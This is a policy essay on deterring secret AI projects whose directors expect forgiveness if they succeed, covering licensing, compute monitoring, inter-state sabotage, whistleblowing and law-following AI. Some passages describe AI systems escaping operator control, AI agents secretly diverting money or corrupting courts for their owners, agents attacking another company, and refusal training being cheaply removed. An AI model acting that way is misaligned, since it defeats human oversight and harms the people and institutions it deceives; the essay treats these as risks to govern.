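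Unlike a larger fine, an inspection that finds the project halfway through makes success less likely and punishment more likely. Suppose regular inspections cut the confident developer's estimate of success from 0.6 to 0.3 and raise his chance of punishment after failure from 0.5 to 0.9. Even if ratification is certain, the penalty needed to deter him falls from 2,900 to 280 / (0.7 × 0.9), or about 444.

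The research on certainty is less helpful about punishing winners. NIJ says the evidence concerns the chance of being caught and does not show more deterrence from a higher chance of conviction or imprisonment. For ordinary crimes, an arrest is unpleasant in itself and usually leads to something worse. Daniel Nagin, an economist and criminologist whose work NIJ relied on, has written that "certainty must result in a distasteful consequence" if it is to deter, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence is based on certainty of apprehension, not severity of punishment*. Directors who announce their own breakthrough are certain to be identified, but that is no threat to them if they expect a pardon.

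### A promise that is hard to keep

The state would therefore like the directors to believe that *r* is zero. It can announce that it will never accept a forbidden model or forgive the people who made it. This announcement is easy to make, and if the directors believe it, the penalty required for the confident developer falls by three-quarters.

Developers have reason to doubt the threat of punishment, because the state's interests will change once the model exists. The threat may prevent a project before it starts, but it can't prevent one that has already succeeded. Becker counted the cost of crime to society as the harm it does, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. After a successful breach, the harm has already happened and the offenders are publicly known, so a government that considered only the costs it could still avoid would count only the cost of punishment.

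The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this general problem in 1977. A government may say that it will never build dams to protect houses on a flood plain, hoping that nobody will build there. If people build anyway, the government will be better off protecting them than letting them drown. People can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement.

For most crimes, the government has a good reason to punish an offender, because letting one burglar go would encourage others. But a decisive AI breakthrough may happen only once, and the government may think it will never need to deter similar offenders. Suppose it values deterring later offenders at 100 and puts the harm from punishing the directors at 400, because the staff who understand the model would leave and a foreign rival would catch up. It would then pardon the directors, even if it had said it would punish them.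 If it put the harm at only 50, it would punish them.

The directors could increase what the government would lose by punishing them if they made sure that only a few people know how to run the model, or supplied it to hospitals before telling anyone how they trained it. The government can reduce that loss by learning to run the model without them, so that it can keep the model and still send the directors to prison.

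Passing a statute only partly helps. Weil observes that a legislature can make liability clear in advance, whereas courts have no credible way to announce their policy before a case arrives. But the legislature that passes a ban can also forgive a breach of it, as Congress did for the telephone companies in 2008. A developer therefore has to predict what legislators will want after the breakthrough, which he cannot learn from the text of the ban.

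A government's decision depends on many people, though, and they may not all be weighing the country's gains and losses. A prosecutor may care about her oath, and voters may be angry enough to demand a trial that makes the country poorer. In experiments that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, most participants spent their own money at least once to punish people who had not contributed to a shared fund, even though they would never meet them again. South Korea's president reversed himself in 1995 partly because the public was furious. Such anger makes a threat more believable, since people may carry it out even when they no longer benefit from doing so.

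The winners have a similar difficulty making their own promises credible. They might offer to obey a new regulator or share their profits in return for a pardon. Delaney doubts that much the United States said or did before gaining a decisive advantage would bind it afterwards, because the usual pressures would no longer work. The same would be true of a company with that much power. A government that pardoned such a company could give up its legal claim for nothing, so it has a reason to refuse while refusing still has some effect.

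## Which penalties still work against someone who might win?

A government that wants to punish the directors today may want to forgive them once it sees what their model can do. Penalties therefore work best while the project is unfinished and the government still wants to stop it. Later penalties can work if they target people who gain little from success, or if the government has no power to cancel them.

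### Before the model is finished

A licence makes the developer satisfy a regulator before training starts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of recent proposals, recommends a treaty that would impose extra requirements on development above a set amount of computing power. Under such a rule, a prosecutor has to prove only the size of the training run and that the developer had no licence, not that the model was dangerous. Licensing restrains companies that work in the open and want to keep doing so, but the directors of the secret project would not apply.

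To catch the directors, the regulator has to know who is using large numbers of chips. Cloud companies could report their biggest customers, but the directors rent through subsidiaries. If the law required a report on anyone renting more than 1,000 chips, 20 subsidiaries could rent 1,000 each, or 20,000 in total, without being reported. So cloud companies would have to find out who owns their customers. Monitoring will also become less effective as developers learn to train the same model with fewer chips.

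Once officials find a project, they need a way to stop it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, studied a related emergency, an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. They conclude that American officials have no quick, lawful way to cut off its electricity. If private firms refused to help, officials would have to go to court. They would also have to find the hardware, and on-site backup power might keep it running, as it did for data centres in two recent events when the grid connection failed. A training run that lasts months gives a court more time than an escaped system would, but officials would still need a workable way to carry out the court's order. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it.

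Some laws make preparation a crime. The US Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to take part knowingly in developing an atomic weapon without authority. The minimum sentence is 25 years, even for an attempt or a conspiracy, so prosecutors do not have to wait for a working bomb. An AI version would need a clear line between forbidden and ordinary work, because engineers use the same chips and much of the same code for both. An offence defined by the size of the training run would be easy to prove, while one defined by the directors' aim would cover smaller projects but require evidence such as internal plans. Under either definition, prosecutors could act before there was any breakthrough for the government to accept, but the law would not deter directors who were sure that nobody would find them in time.

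### Sabotage between states

Police cannot enter a foreign government's data centre, but rival states could threaten to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state watches its rival for signs of a bid for dominance, especially AI systems that do AI research without human help, and escalates step by step if it sees them.

The threat of sabotage does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish a winner. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that sabotage comes before the rival succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. The saboteur doesn't have to be identifiable, since the rival loses its project either way.

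David Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors, tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He finds three main faults:

- **Red lines.** AI systems take over research gradually, so a state can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Rivals would want inspections to see how far it had got, but they would need a credible threat to obtain inspections, and inspections to know when to make the threat.
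- **Capability.** A developer whose training run is sabotaged can go back to a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. Sabotage is therefore likely to delay a project without ending it.
- **Stakes.** A state that expects to gain world dominance may put up with delays. To deter it, rivals might have to threaten targets unconnected with AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

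AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of a rival's progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, and sabotage during such a crisis could look like the first attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. They also think a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have said they might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how severe, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

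Hendrycks and Khoja quote a harder objection from researchers at the RAND Corporation. A state loses its project whether it halts or is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that carries on must spend heavily on protecting its sites and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These drawbacks are real but small compared with the prize they describe. The threat would be stronger if a state that halted got something in return. Delaney thinks China might limit its own AI development if the United States slowed down too, and halting would then be better for the United States than being sabotaged.

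Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Spies can see both more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. But everyone would wait longer for some of the benefits of AI.

### People who carry the risk without the prize

The directors need engineers to build the model, and a much smaller penalty could deter an engineer. Suppose she could earn $1 million elsewhere, or $5 million if the project succeeded and nothing if it failed. Suppose also that she shares the confident developer's expectations of a 60% chance of success, certain forgiveness if it succeeds and a 50% chance of punishment if it fails. A penalty she considered as bad as losing $10 million would be enough to keep her away ((0.6 × 5 − 1) / 0.2), whereas the developer would need one of $2.9 billion. Several years in prison might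 well be that bad for her.

A junior engineer also has less reason than the directors to expect forgiveness. Fiji's 2010 immunity decree, for example, left out soldiers who had joined the seizure of Parliament. A government that needs the directors' help to run the model may not need hers.

Liability of this kind requires proof that the person knew enough to be at fault. A careful company would tell each employee as little as possible, so the law has to reach senior people who arranged not to know. American law already does this in some fields. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites two Supreme Court cases, from 1943 and 1975, that upheld the convictions of senior officers for their employees' violations. The officers could be convicted without knowing about the violations, but they had a defence if they had been powerless to prevent them.

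Slabe himself proposes a new offence for companies. Writing after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, he argues that no existing crime fits the attack, because an AI system has no guilty mind in law and is not an employee. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system had caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would escape conviction only if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. A court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model or to run a compliance programme under supervision.

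Slabe modelled this proposal on a British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud. It would give an open company a strong reason to document its safeguards. It would do much less against the secret project, because it applies only after serious harm, and the directors may finish without harming anyone. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave.

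The same structure might work better against suppliers. A data centre could be guilty of failing to prevent a forbidden training run unless it had made reasonable checks on its customer. Slabe mentions that TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 over its inadequate anti-money-laundering programme and paid about $3 billion in all. A supplier with thousands of customers gains little from one customer's breakthrough, so it has good reason to be careful, as Apple and Google were over TikTok. But an investor who owns a fifth of the secret company shares the prize, so deterring him takes a penalty closer to the directors'.

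Employees can also expose the project. If each of 40 employees independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 55%. If each has a 5% chance, it is 87%. Protection from dismissal helps, but an employee who reports the project may also make her own shares worthless. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in larger cases. California's AI statute caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the same share would give her at most $300,000 per violation, and larger fines would allow larger rewards.

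The directors may soon need fewer people. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) points out that AI agents built only for loyalty would have little reason to fear prison or damage to their careers, and would be less likely to leak. It cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than humans did. If such agents let the directors cut their staff from 40 to five, the chance of a report within a year would fall from 55% to about 10%.

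### AI that refuses illegal orders

If AI systems do the work, the law could require them to refuse illegal parts of it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that in high-stakes settings, especially government, AI agents should serve their users only within the law. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that suits the person they serve, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which describes the proposal, explains that the law on human agents already assumes that employees must obey the law whatever their employer says.

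O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that, in the most sensitive settings, anyone who wants to use an AI agent should first have to show that it follows the law. They also suggest technical barriers to keep agents that would break the law for their users off large computing systems.

Threatening the AI itself with punishment may not work. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives three reasons. Companies may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business, humans may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and its motives may be so unlike a person's that the threat has no effect. The alternative is an AI that treats the law as a standard for its own conduct, much as Hart thought officials must. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. An AI built to think like that man might reason as the directors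 do, and help them win on the grounds that no court would punish the winner.

O'Keefe has also argued that this kind of AI is needed to make promises credible. Suppose two companies agree that whichever succeeds first will share its profits with the other. The winner's AI agent could secretly earn money and send it to the winner's shareholders, leaving the company nothing to share. It might also corrupt the courts in which the loser would sue. Each company can foresee this and knows it might lose, so it won't sign. Signing would make more sense if both companies had to use agents that obeyed the law and the contract, and each could check that the other's agents did so.

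Patell and Guest argue that ordinary promises fail here for two general reasons: a breakthrough may leave the winner with little to lose by breaking a promise, and power may change what the winner wants. An agent that kept refusing its owner would deal with both, since the owner's later wishes would not matter. The directors could then offer more than their word in return for a pardon. Maas and Olasunkanmi would use the same method to bind states to treaties.

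Relying on law-following AI has serious difficulties. Patell and Guest say that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its refusal training. The other side would also need to be sure that no second, unrestricted model existed, and that the restricted one would not help build an unrestricted successor. The directors of a secret project would leave the restriction out, so law-following AI helps against them mainly when it belongs to somebody else, such as a bank whose AI agents refuse to hide payments or a ministry whose AI agents refuse the directors' orders.

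The ministry's agents would also have to know which law to follow. If a usurper decreed that they must stop paying the judges, they would face the question that divided the courts in Rhodesia, which was whether effective control is enough to make a regime's decrees law. Agents that treated it as enough would start obeying him once he looked secure, and if they ran the ministries, their obedience would make him secure. A constitution that forbids courts to validate a coup could give them a clearer instruction.

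### Penalties that a pardon cannot reach

A developer could hand over something valuable in advance, which it would lose if it broke the rules. Patell and Guest consider a version in which the United States might place money or other assets in escrow, held by an independent third party, as security for a promise not to threaten other countries' survival. They see three problems. If the assets are returned on a fixed date, the owner can wait until then and break its promise afterward. A sum that looks enormous when it is deposited may look trivial after a breakthrough. And a winner might be strong enough to take the assets back by force.

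To solve the first problem, they propose depositing AI chips in another country indefinitely. The owner would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. A treaty could require companies to do the same. The host would still have to decide that a breach had occurred, but the developer's own government would have no say. Depositing chips suits developers who want others to trust them, so the secret project would avoid it unless the law made it a condition of buying chips.

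Ordinary forfeiture can also be hard to undo if it happens early. In American drug and racketeering cases, the government's title to the proceeds dates from the crime, so anyone who later buys them knowing where they came from can lose them. A court still has to order the forfeiture, and a pardon might come first. But in 1877 the Supreme Court held that a pardon does not entitle anyone to money that has already gone into the Treasury, which only Congress can return.

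A pardon has no effect on claims in other countries. Augusto Pinochet, who took power in Chile in a 1973 coup, had an amnesty at home. But in October 1998 British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge, who wanted to try him for crimes including torture. Britain held him for more than 16 months before sending him home because of his health. He died in 2006 without a conviction, although by then Chilean courts had removed his immunity and judges had charged him.

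An AI company with customers in Europe could likewise face EU fines after an American pardon. Foreign penalties only work if the company has assets abroad or its directors travel. If ten governments each had an 80% chance of forgiving the directors, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would forgive them would be only about 11%. In practice the governments would influence one another, and if one was tempted by the company's model, the rest probably would be too.

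### When carrying on looks safer than stopping

Severe punishment can also discourage a developer from stopping once he has started. Suppose the confident developer starts anyway and has doubts halfway through. If he carries on, he faces a 20% chance of punishment, because he expects a 40% chance of failure and the state punishes half of those failures. If he quietly stops, the evidence remains, and he might face a 30% chance that somebody exposes him. A heavier penalty would then make stopping even less attractive than carrying on, so no penalty would persuade him to stop.

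Immunity for developers who stop and report themselves would change this. A developer who stopped would be left with the 20 he could earn lawfully, so the penalty of 2,900 that was enough to deter him at the start would also be enough to make him stop.

But the same promise tempts people who have not yet started. The doubtful developer has one chance in ten of gaining 1,000. If he can find out halfway whether the project will work, and report himself free of charge if it won't, he risks nothing by trying. No penalty would then deter him, although 178 was enough before. Reporting must therefore cost something. If it costs 110, he expects 19 from starting (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × (20 − 110)), slightly less than the 20 he gets by complying. But this raises the penalty needed to make the confident developer stop to 3,450. Few companies could pay that, so the threat would have to include prison.

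Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that reports it before an investigation begins, though it has generally excluded ringleaders. Because only the first qualifies, each member has a reason to report before the others do. Under a similar rule, an engineer on a secret AI project could report its directors and go free, so the directors would be wary of hiring anyone. But if the rule excluded the directors as ringleaders, they would gain nothing by reporting the project and would have a strong reason to finish it.

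Political scientists have found a similar pattern among rulers. Dictators such as Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines used to retire safely abroad. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric 2018) found that leaders responsible for mass atrocities once went into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders. Since 1998, when Pinochet was arrested and the treaty creating the International Criminal Court was adopted, they have been about six times less likely to do so. Exile is still possible for a ruler with a strong protector. Syria's Bashar al-Assad, one of Krcmaric's examples of a ruler who clung to power, fled to Russia in December 2024.

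Krcmaric argues that atrocities now rule out a safe exile, which both deters leaders from committing them and gives leaders who have committed them a reason to cling to power. His dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma*, calls fighting on without a safe exile "gambling for resurrection". His figures are better evidence of clinging to power than of deterrence, because they record where leaders went, not how many atrocities they decided against.

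In The Monkey Cage (2011), the political scientist James Hollyer argued that heavier penalties hardly affect a leader who expects to die in office, so the most ruthless leaders may be the most willing to accept them. A company's willingness to accept severe penalties is likewise weak evidence that it intends to obey. Chicago Policy Review's *Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* (2017) describes work by Monika Nalepa and Emilia Powell on how a guilty dictator's choices may change when the opposition has also killed civilians, since international courts could then prosecute both sides.

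Whether a ruler gives up power also seems to depend on what they can keep afterwards. Escribà-Folch and Wright (2015), in *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival*, studied dictatorships whose neighbours had put human rights abusers on trial. Regimes built around one person became less likely to give way to democracy, but other dictatorships did not. Escribà-Folch and Wright's explanation is that institutions such as a ruling party can protect the old elite's interests after a transition.

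The directors resemble the first group, because everything they have depends on the project. A government that wants them to stop could let them keep their other lawful businesses and offer a much shorter sentence for surrendering the unfinished model. The offer would have to expire before the model was finished, because after that they could use it to bargain for a full pardon.
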